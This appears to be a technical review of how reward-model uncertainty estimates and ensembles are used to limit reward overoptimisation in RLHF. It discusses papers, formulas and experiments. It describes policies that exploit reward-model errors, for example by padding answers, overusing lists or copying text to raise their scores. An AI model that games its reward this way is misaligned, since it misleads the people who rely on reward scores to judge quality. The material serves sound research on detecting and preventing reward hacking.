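Expected calibration error measures how far predicted preference probabilities are from labellers' actual choices. The calculation groups predictions by probability, compares each group's average prediction with the share of labellers who agreed, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. If a model predicts 80% for 200 pairs and 90% for another 100, and the true shares are 75% and 90%, the error is 3.3 percentage points. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has no calibration error if the test includes each pair in both orders.

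The confident-but-wrong rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval of r ± c·u, where u is the estimated standard deviation and c a chosen multiplier, and counts a prediction as confident if the two intervals do not overlap. The rate is zero for a model that is never confident, so one also needs the confident-and-right rate. Both rates depend on whether the rewards are centred. Without centring, and with c = 2, models A and B above give the two responses intervals from −0.8 to 4.8 and from −1.8 to 3.8, which overlap widely although the models agree on the comparison.

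Researchers can also check whether the estimated uncertainty correlates with the actual error, usually in a simulation where another model supplies the true labels, as in the previous section. Finally, the uncertainty should rise with the error on responses unlike the training data, such as text in a new language or from a heavily optimised policy.

### An early negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, starting every member from the same pretrained model. The ensembles' combined predictions were well calibrated, but their estimates of epistemic uncertainty were poor.

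They then used the members' disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. From each random set of 16, they labeled the comparison with the most disagreement, until they had 4,096 labels. Models with 417 million parameters learned no more from these labels than from labels for randomly chosen comparisons.

To measure errors directly, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions. At best, the rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model, but they did not test ensembles built from different pretrained models.

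A correlation of 0.36 doesn't necessarily mean that the variance estimates are poor. If each error were normally distributed with exactly the estimated variance, and the logarithm of that variance had a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the correlation between the log variance and the log squared error would still be only 0.41, because a draw from a wide distribution often lands near zero. The labelling experiment is separate evidence against the estimates, but Gleave and Irving acknowledge that the comparisons may have been about equally informative.

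Their test on unfamiliar data was also mild. The 417-million-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 61.4% of comparisons of news summaries, close to its 61.8% on Reddit summaries. A policy exploiting a reward model can produce much stranger text.

### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four estimators: 20 small nonlinear heads on a frozen network, eight LoRA adapters, dropout on a DPO policy, and a Bayesian last layer. It starts them from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It tests LoRA and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

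The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, and also trained it on datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000. They tested every version on RewardBench. Their ranking score is

CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W),

where W is the accuracy, CT the confident-and-right rate and CF the confident-but-wrong rate.

No estimator was best in every setting. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but trailed the small heads on UltraFeedback. Both methods keep the network frozen and did much better with a Skywork model than with a general one. With general models, LoRA and dropout did better than these two methods because they can adapt the network. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They conclude that model size and initialisation matter most, and that most earlier work could have benefited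 from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling.

The advice is sensible, but part of the gain comes from extra data. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 95 times as many comparisons as the largest of the three training sets contains. The Bayesian formula counts only the new comparisons, so its margins do not reflect what the network learned before.

The ranking score can also be higher for a reward model that makes more confident errors. For example, two reward models might each be right on 80% of pairs. If the first is confident and right on 50% of all pairs and confident and wrong on 4%, its score is 0.48. If the second is confident and right on 70% and confident and wrong on 12%, its score is 0.50, so it ranks higher despite making three times as many confident errors. That may suit a developer who is choosing which comparisons to label, but confident errors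 are the ones that a policy can exploit despite an uncertainty penalty.

### Why calibration may not protect a policy

Uncertainty estimates that are calibrated on average over a fixed set of responses can still be unreliable for the responses that optimisation selects, because it selects those with high scores. In the first section's example, the scores of 16 equally good responses have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one point. If the estimator reports that standard deviation correctly, a 90% interval covers the true quality of a random response 90% of the time, but that of the highest-scoring response only 0.95¹⁶ = 44% of the time. With 128 responses, the latter figure falls to 0.1%. Conformal intervals have the same problem, because the highest-scoring response is not exchangeable with a random one. An exact Bayesian posterior with the right prior would already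 have shrunk the highest scores, but none of these estimators provides one.

An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a model gives 1% of its predictions a 95% chance of being right when the true chance is 50%. These predictions add at most 0.45 percentage points to the calibration error, and *RewardUQ* accepts models with an error of up to 5 points. If 1% of a policy's responses get the highest scores because of such a mistake, best-of-100 sampling returns one of them 63% of the time.

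Policy training then changes the text the reward model scores. A last-layer estimate can flag an unusual combination of features but will miss a flaw that the features do not represent.

A more relevant test checks the uncertainty estimates on the responses that optimisation selects. A developer can run best-of-n at several values of n, collect new labels on the selected responses and check whether the estimated uncertainty rises with the reward model's error. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of a particular training method. Its ranking therefore does not show which estimator would remain reliable under optimisation.

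## Penalising uncertain rewards during optimisation

An uncertainty estimate protects a policy only if it changes which responses are rewarded during training. The most direct way to do this is to score each response with several reward models and combine the results into one conservative score. Developers can also fine-tune the reward model to give conservative scores, add a term to the policy's loss, or send uncertain cases to a stronger judge.

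### Combining an ensemble's scores

Suppose five reward models score a suspect response 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.0, and all five score a safe response 1.5. The suspect response has a mean score m of 1.6 and a variance v of 0.644. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to turn such scores into a reward:

| Rule | Combined reward | Suspect response | Safe response |
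|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | Lowest score | 0 | 1.5 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | m − λv | 1.28 | 1.5 |

The suspect response scores higher under the mean, and the safe one scores higher under the two cautious rules. The cautious rules may not be right, because the suspect response is better on average if each of the five models is equally likely to be correct. The case for caution is that optimisation selects for overrated responses. When a policy has found a response with four high scores and one low one, the low score is more likely to be correct than it would be for a random response with the same scores.

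The worst-case rule has no coefficient to tune, but the size of the ensemble acts as one, because adding members increases the penalty. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

Both cautious rules need centred scores. If one member scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, it almost always gives the lowest score, and the worst-case rule amounts to using that member alone.

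### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single expression. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a response. With an ensemble of K members, each member's score has probability 1/K. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution q to lower the average reward, but pays for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

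min over q of (E_q[r] + τ · KL(q ‖ p)).

This is the policy problem from the first section with the sign of the reward reversed, so the same algebra solves it. Define q⋆(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/τ) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/τ)]. The total then equals τ · KL(q ‖ q⋆) − τ log C. It is lowest when q equals q⋆, which leaves

r̃ = −τ · log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

At τ = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the suspect response's lowest score from 20% to 65%, which lowers the average reward from 1.6 to 0.70. Adding the penalty of 0.47 for changing the weights gives an r̃ of 1.18 after rounding. The safe response keeps its reward of 1.5 because its scores are all equal.

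When τ is very large, any change is too expensive for the adversary, and r̃ approaches the mean. When τ approaches zero, changes cost almost nothing, and r̃ approaches the lowest score. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean m and variance s², then E_p[exp(−r/τ)] = exp(−m/τ + s²/(2τ²)), so

r̃ = m − s²/(2τ).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ).

For an ensemble, the Gaussian form can give a value below the lowest score, which the exact formula never does. Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, which gives 0.805 for the suspect response. At τ = 0.1, the Gaussian form gives 1.6 − 0.805/0.2, or about −2.4, although no member scored the response below 0, while the exact formula gives 0.16. The results differ because four similar scores and one outlier are far from normally distributed, and a small τ magnifies the difference.

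Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian form as a default for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution is hard to infer from a few scores. But for small τ, the exact formula seems better, since its result stays within the range of the members' scores.

The setting λ = 1/(2τ) is also less principled than it looks, because it uses the policy's KL penalty as the adversary's cost. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two play different roles and need not be equal. A KL penalty of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, whereas one of the 2023 PPO experiments with ensembles used λ = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances, but their paper is purely theoretical and has no experiments comparing these values.

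The same paper also derives an optimistic reward, τ · log E_p[exp(r/τ)], by treating the choice of response as Bayesian inference, so probability theory alone does not require pessimism. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/τ), so each member of the ensemble gives its own multiplier. The optimistic reward corresponds to the arithmetic mean of these multipliers, the mean score to their geometric mean and the pessimistic reward to their harmonic mean. At τ = 1, these means are 6.1, 5.0 and 3.2 for the suspect response, compared with 4.5 for the safe one, so only the harmonic mean favours the safe response.

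### The 2023 ensemble experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was the first study to test whether ensembles counter overoptimisation in language models. It used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons, which covered up to 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the initial weights of their output layers and the order of the training examples. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people.

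The main best-of-n experiment used 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and up to 12,500 samples per prompt. Compared with the average result of optimising against a single ensemble member, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it (the abstract gives 70%). The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in either case, but optimising the ensemble mean led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy.

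Since the mean shared in these gains, much of the benefit probably came from averaging out errors. If five members have independent errors of equal size, their mean has an error 45% as large. In the earlier example with 16 equally good responses, averaging would cut the overrating of the chosen response from 1.77 points to 0.79.

With PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty. With noisy labels, a penalty of 0.01 was enough under either cautious rule, without notably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The ensemble members' disagreement about the policy's responses grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean reward, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

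Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and three did noticeably worse. Most reasonable values of λ worked. The gains remained with more data or with proxies about as large as the policy.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models were very small by 2026 standards. Random label flips are also an easy kind of noise to handle. Real disagreement often follows a pattern, such as some labellers consistently favouring long answers, and reward models can all learn it.

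### One worst case for the whole policy

Penalising each response separately treats every uncertain response as overrated, even when they can't all be overrated at once. Suppose one feature of a reward model is +3 for very formal answers and −3 for very informal ones, and the comparison data don't show which people prefer. Both kinds of answer have uncertain scores, so both receive a penalty. But if the model overrates formal answers because of this feature, it must underrate informal ones.

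AdvPO (adversarial policy optimisation), which Zhang and colleagues built on their last-layer uncertainty estimate, looks for one worst case that applies to the whole policy. Let θ̂ be the reward model's output weights and g the policy's average feature vector minus that of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The adversary may choose any weights θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ b², where the matrix M summarises the features in the comparison data. The lowest advantage over the reference responses that these weights allow is

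θ̂ᵀg − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO trains the policy to maximise this value, with the usual KL penalty. If the policy is formal half the time and informal half the time, and the reference responses are neutral, g is zero and so is the penalty. With b = 1 and M equal to the identity matrix, a separate penalty on each response would average 3. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that AdvPO is less conservative than penalties on individual responses. But AdvPO protects only the average reward, so individual prompts can still get overrated answers.

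Zhang and colleagues used both GPT-4 and human labellers to compare the trained policies, because GPT-4 alone showed position bias. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Anthropic dialogues | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0%–20.0% | 75%–18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%–25.0% | 55%–39% |
| Same uncertainty estimate, penalty on each response | 36.0%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
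| Ensemble of three, penalty on each response | 43.0%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

Much of the adversarial method's lead over plain PPO on summaries seems to come from the reference responses, which were of high quality for that task. The lead is much smaller over PPO that also used the reference responses, and this comparison best isolates the effect of the adversary. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference response cannot change which policy is best under ordinary PPO, so the reference responses may have helped PPO by making its training more stable.

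AdvPO needs the reward model's training data to compute M, and a developer using somebody else's reward model may not have it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this requirement with SignCert-PO. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and a response's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average. SignCert-PO computes how far the output weights would have to move to change the sign of A, which is |A|/d, where d is the distance between the response's features and the group's average features. It then multiplies A by

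1 − εd/|A|.

Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1, with distances of 2 and 10. At ε = 0.2, their factors are 0.6 and −1. The negative factor reverses the update, so training makes the second response less likely even though it scored above average. Ono and colleagues deliberately keep negative factors.

The SignCert-PO paper reports a higher win rate than AdvPO and variance-penalised ensembles in most settings, as judged by a gold reward model. A weakness is that SignCert-PO treats every direction in feature space as equally uncertain. Without the comparison data, it cannot distinguish a feature that labellers compared thousands of times from one they never compared.

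GRPO can also undo a penalty, because it standardises the rewards within each group. Pan and colleagues point out that this gives a single extreme reward a disproportionately large advantage. If seven responses score 0 and an eighth scores 10, the eighth has a standardised advantage of 2.65, and it keeps that advantage even if a penalty lowers its score to 1. A developer can avoid this by reducing the advantage after standardising, or by only subtracting the group's average, as Ono and colleagues do.

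### Averaging weights instead of scores

WARM (weight-averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models and scores responses with the resulting single network. This avoids the extra computation of scoring with an ensemble. Averaging the weights gives exactly the mean score for linear output layers on the same frozen features, but only approximates it for entire networks. The approximation works best when the networks started from the same model and their weights have stayed close together.

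WARM has no uncertainty penalty because merging the networks discards the differences between their scores. In the example with five scores, it would give the suspect response roughly the mean score of 1.6, and so would probably rank it above the safe one.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compares WARM with ensembles and with its own form of weight averaging. The method copies the feed-forward layers of one network into eight experts, trains them on preference data and merges them into a single reward model. During PPO with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, the UMM-RM versions that activated four or six experts per token in training generally reached higher gold rewards than WARM and all three ensemble rules.

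The baseline reward models were poor. A single model agreed with labellers on 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than chance. The three ensemble rules reached between 54.6% and 55.0%, so the choice of rule hardly affected accuracy. UMM-RM's gold reward also fell after its peak, though it stayed well above that of a single reward model. WARM's main attraction is that it takes less compute to run than a full ensemble, but a full ensemble retains more information where disagreement among reward models is a useful warning.

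### A supervised loss as pessimism

DPO has no separate reward to penalise, but an extra term in its loss can have a similar effect. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts with an adversary that chooses a reward function both to fit the comparisons and to give the policy a low reward relative to some baseline responses, such as the preferred responses in the data.

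The first section showed that, for a fixed reward r, the best policy π⋆ reaches an objective of τ log Z(x), and that r(x, y) = τ log[π⋆(y | x)/μ(y | x)] + τ log Z(x). Subtracting the average reward of the baseline responses cancels τ log Z(x) and leaves

−τ · E_baseline[log(π⋆(y | x)/μ(y | x))].

The adversary minimises this term together with the loss on the comparisons. Since μ is fixed, minimising the term means making the baseline responses more likely under π⋆, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The resulting method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), adds a supervised loss to the DPO loss. The derivation requires that the solution doesn't depend on whether the adversary or the policy optimises first, which Liu and colleagues prove under certain conditions.

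The supervised term also removes the DPO failure described in the first section, where a policy could minimise the loss while giving nearly all its probability to a response that no labeller saw. In a similar three-response example from Liu and colleagues, RPO puts all the probability on the preferred response.

The evidence for RPO is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that it beat DPO on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. But *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that RPO did worse than DPO with a 1-billion-parameter model. RPO's summaries beat human-written ones 34.0% of the time, compared with 38.8% for DPO. On a task of writing positive film reviews, RPO scored 93.5% and DPO 95.0%. The supervised term pulls the policy towards the baseline responses, which can limit the policy when those responses are mediocre.

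### Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues propose a different remedy, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET). It starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. Draw n responses to each prompt and select the one with the highest reward.
2. Measure how much higher the selected responses score than reference responses.
3. Adjust the reward model to reduce this lead while still fitting the human comparisons.

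If the comparisons support a high score, lowering it increases the loss on the data, so the score stays high. If the comparisons contain little information about the response, its score can fall without increasing the loss much. Best-of-n sampling finds the highest-scoring response in each group, so PET doesn't need to train a second network as an opponent.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model in this way with n = 64. They then used PPO to train summarisation policies with and without a KL penalty. The table shows how often an open-weight judge, Qwen2.5-32B, preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is in brackets.

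| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward but not the one trained on the pessimistic reward. This is strong evidence that PET removed errors that PPO would otherwise exploit, but weaker evidence that it produces better summaries, because the ordinary reward with a KL penalty did almost as well. Combining the pessimistic reward with a KL penalty gave a lower win rate than using either alone.

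PET did better on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier defined the true reward. It scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with an ordinary reward and a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues also prove that best-of-n with a pessimistic reward does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other reward whose choices the comparison data cover. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true reward.

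### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Pessimism steers the language model away from responses with uncertain rewards, including good ones. If a better judge is available, a developer can use it to compare the uncertain responses instead. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter preference model that also estimates its own epistemic uncertainty about each pair. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses. The method uses only epistemic uncertainty because a better judge cannot resolve real disagreement between people.

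The researchers compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The figures are accuracies on two tests of reward models:

| Share of pairs sent | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
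| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but selecting pairs by uncertainty still saved time because it needed fewer of them to reach similar accuracy. On RewardBench, sending the judge 9.2% of pairs, selected by uncertainty, took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, while sending it 42.5%, selected at random, took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

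The benefit for a trained policy was much smaller. Xu and colleagues used the combined judgements in reinforcement learning, where each response's advantage is its average lead over three others. Sending 18.3% of pairs to the judge raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard to 29.8%, from 28.1% without the judge. Sending 17.5% at random gave 28.5%, and sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, which is below the baseline. A stronger judge is unlikely to have done that much harm, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the reported gain.

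The way the method converts verdicts into scores may also limit it. It treats the judge's choice as nearly certain, with a probability of 1 − ε. If ε were 0.01, the preferred response would get a lead of 4.6 points, whereas a 73% prediction from the preference model gives a lead of 1. The pairs on which the preference model was most uncertain would then have the most influence on the policy. Using the judge's measured accuracy in place of 1 − ε would reduce this problem. At 80% accuracy, the lead would be 1.4 points.

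### How strong the penalty should be

The right value of λ depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so no single value suits every model. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so keeping the same balance between them requires halving λ. Developers should therefore centre the scores and fix their scale before tuning λ.

Labelled pairs can then narrow the range. Under the variance penalty, the more certain of two responses ranks higher once λ exceeds the difference in their means divided by the difference in their variances. For the suspect and safe responses, this threshold is 0.1/0.644, or about 0.16. If a third response has a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 2, and people prefer it to the safe response, λ must be below 1.5/2 = 0.75 to rank that pair correctly. Any value between 0.16 and 0.75 ranks both pairs correctly.

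With a few hundred such pairs, preferably from responses that best-of-n selects at large n, a developer can choose the λ that ranks the most pairs correctly. The developer can reuse the same samples and ensemble scores for every λ, so the labels are the main expense. A policy trained with reinforcement learning will move further from the reference policy than best-of-n does, so the developer still needs to check the chosen λ during training.

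In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) show why the test should include a version that ignores the reward model. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, and used its error on other responses as the penalty. They then chose among answers to school maths problems using a weighted mix of reward and penalty, after scaling both to the same mean and variance.

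| Weight on the penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy with 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model only) | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 (penalty only) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

A weight of 0.8 worked best, but the penalty alone did almost as well. The method mostly chose typical answers, which are often correct in maths. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the penalty alone reached 22.1% with 512 samples, compared with 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for the reward model alone. That result is stronger evidence of the reward model's weakness than of the right amount of caution. For open-ended requests, the most typical answer may be bland.

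Several signs suggest that a penalty is too strong:

- The combined reward is often below the lowest score in the ensemble.
- A held-out judge prefers a policy trained on the plain mean, at a similar KL divergence.
- Quality improves when the developer weakens the KL penalty, as it did with PET.
- Ignoring the reward model's scores hardly changes which responses win.

If the ensemble members' disagreement about the policy's responses keeps growing during training, the penalty is probably too weak. If disagreement stays flat, the penalty may be strong enough, or the policy may be exploiting an error that all the members share.

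## Checking for errors that all reward models in an ensemble share

Disagreement that stays flat is hard to interpret because the members of an ensemble disagree only where their errors differ. Suppose five reward models each add one point for every 100 extra words, although people don't care about length. An answer with 300 words of padding gets three undeserved points from every member. The padding adds no variance between the members, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't remove those points.

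This error cannot be detected from the scores alone, so finding it takes evidence from outside the ensemble. If people did value 300 extra words at three points, the five models would give the same scores and would all be right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

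### How much averaging can remove

Suppose each of K members has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation c. Each error then has a shared part with variance cs² and a part of the member's own with variance (1 − c)s². Averaging leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the other part by K, so the mean score has an error variance of

s²(c + (1 − c)/K).

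If the correlation between members' errors is c = 0.5, averaging five members removes 40% of the error variance. Averaging infinitely many would remove only 50%, which would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 29%.

The variance between members averages (1 − c)s² because it includes only the errors that members make separately. The table assumes five members with s = 1. Its last column uses the example from the first section, in which best-of-16 picks the most overrated of 16 equally good responses.

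| Correlation c | Error variance of the mean score | Average variance between members | Overrating of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.69 |

A penalty based on disagreement therefore gets weaker as the mean score gets less reliable.

The formula also assumes that errors average to zero. If every model in the ensemble scores lists two points too high, the mean score is also two points too high, however many models there are.

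### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

The best-known evidence of shared errors comes from Google, where Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the five differed only in a random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. There were three tasks:

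- TL;DR, summarising Reddit posts, with human comparisons.
- Helpfulness, writing an assistant's next reply in a dialogue, also with human comparisons.
- XSum/NLI, summarising news articles, with a reward model that judges whether the article supports the summary.

On held-out TL;DR comparisons, the 3-billion-parameter reward models were almost equally accurate, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on responses selected by optimisation. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored them an average of 2.21 points higher than a single sample. The average gain was 1.96 points when measured by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when measured by models from other runs. Models with the same pretraining therefore shared some of the errors that selection exploits, as Gleave and Irving had suspected a year earlier.

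Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five. Members of a pretraining ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while members of a fine-tuning ensemble differed only in the fine-tuning seed. A larger T5 reward model compared the chosen responses with those of the starting policy. These are the win rates for best-of-n with the mean score and 3-billion-parameter members:

| Task | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
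|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, n = 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, n = 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models. The next table gives the larger model's average score for Helpfulness policies trained with 220-million-parameter reward models, again using the mean score.

| KL penalty τ | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
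|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Quality still fell with the pretraining ensemble, though only at a weaker penalty. With 3-billion-parameter members, the larger model's score for both kinds of ensemble kept rising at even weaker penalties. However, the larger model had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. PaLM 2 Large had not, and its judgements showed more overoptimisation, so a judge that shares training data with the reward models can also share their errors.

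### What the ensembles still missed

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning amplified five habits even with a pretraining ensemble. On Helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparison data. TL;DR summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the post. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because a summary with few claims is easy to support.

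According to the researchers, this happens because the training data constrain the scores of ordinary responses but not of unusual ones, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their conclusion is less optimistic than that of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which used labels from a gold reward model rather than from people.

These measurements show that the policies moved far from the comparison data, but not how much people disliked the results. Some of the extra lists may have been improvements. The models are also tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact win rates matter less now than the finding that reward models pretrained with different seeds still shared errors.

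### The theory from 2026

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains this result by treating each reward model as a random draw from one training procedure. Let r̄ be the average of all the reward models that the procedure could produce. As the number of models in the ensemble, K, grows, the gold reward earned by the best policy for the ensemble's mean score approaches that earned by the best policy for r̄, and the expected difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. If r̄ equals the gold reward, optimizing against a large ensemble therefore works nearly as well as optimizing against the gold reward. But if the procedure tends to produce models that overrate lists, adding models brings the policy closer to one that exploits this shared error.

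The direction of this result is more useful than its rate. The bound contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2R/τ)/τ, where R is the largest absolute reward. With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the constant can reach about 4.9 billion, which makes the bound too loose to be informative for an ensemble of five or even five thousand models. The paper has no ensemble experiments.

Afrin and Shihab study how much a search can exploit the remaining error. If v is the variance of the mean score's error, the response chosen from n candidates is overrated by at most √(2v log n) on average, not counting any error shared by all responses to the prompt. Its true quality is at most twice that amount below that of the best candidate. These bounds require the scores to share a scale and large errors to be no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. Both conditions must also hold for the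 responses being searched, which is hard to ensure when training keeps changing the policy.

They tested five reward models from three model families on maths questions, choosing among 32 answers from a 360-million-parameter model. Compared with the average single reward model, the mean of all five scores reduced overrating and raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, to 10.0%. More elaborate weightings did not reliably beat the plain mean. The test could easily have missed modest differences because it covered only 120 questions and the small model rarely produced a correct answer.

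Their most practical result is that an outside judge's errors can make the ensemble members' errors look more correlated than they are. To estimate c, a developer compares each member's scores with the judge's, so the judge's own errors become part of every member's measured error. Suppose the members' errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.2, and the judge's independent errors also have variance 1. The measured correlation is then (0.2 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.6.

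A second judge with unrelated errors solves this. The developer measures one member's error against the first judge and the other member's error against the second, so the judges' errors cancel on average. But suitable judges are hard to find. The scores of two held-out reward models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Models from different developers

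Few developers can pretrain several large models, but they can combine existing ones at lower cost. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how independent such models are, using nine models from seven developers as judges. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance. It equals K/(1 + (K − 1)c), where K is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges had 1.99 effective votes. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%.

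On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the average error correlation was 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these apparent errors may come from noise in the reference answers, which were the majority votes of 100 people on often ambiguous questions.

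In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models that answered the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Choosing the most accurate base models for an ensemble may therefore make its members' errors more alike.

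Some reported correlations between models' errors partly reflect chance in the outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so chance in the outcome affects all three models' errors alike. Three forecasters who correctly put the probability of every event at 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

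Changing the base model does expose some biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, and the differences in values between the two base models persisted. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, Gemma-based reward models tend to favour words like "love", while Llama-based ones give more weight to words like "freedom". The members of an ensemble that includes both bases would disagree about such answers, but those of an ensemble built only on Gemma probably would not.

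### Does a more conservative starting policy help?

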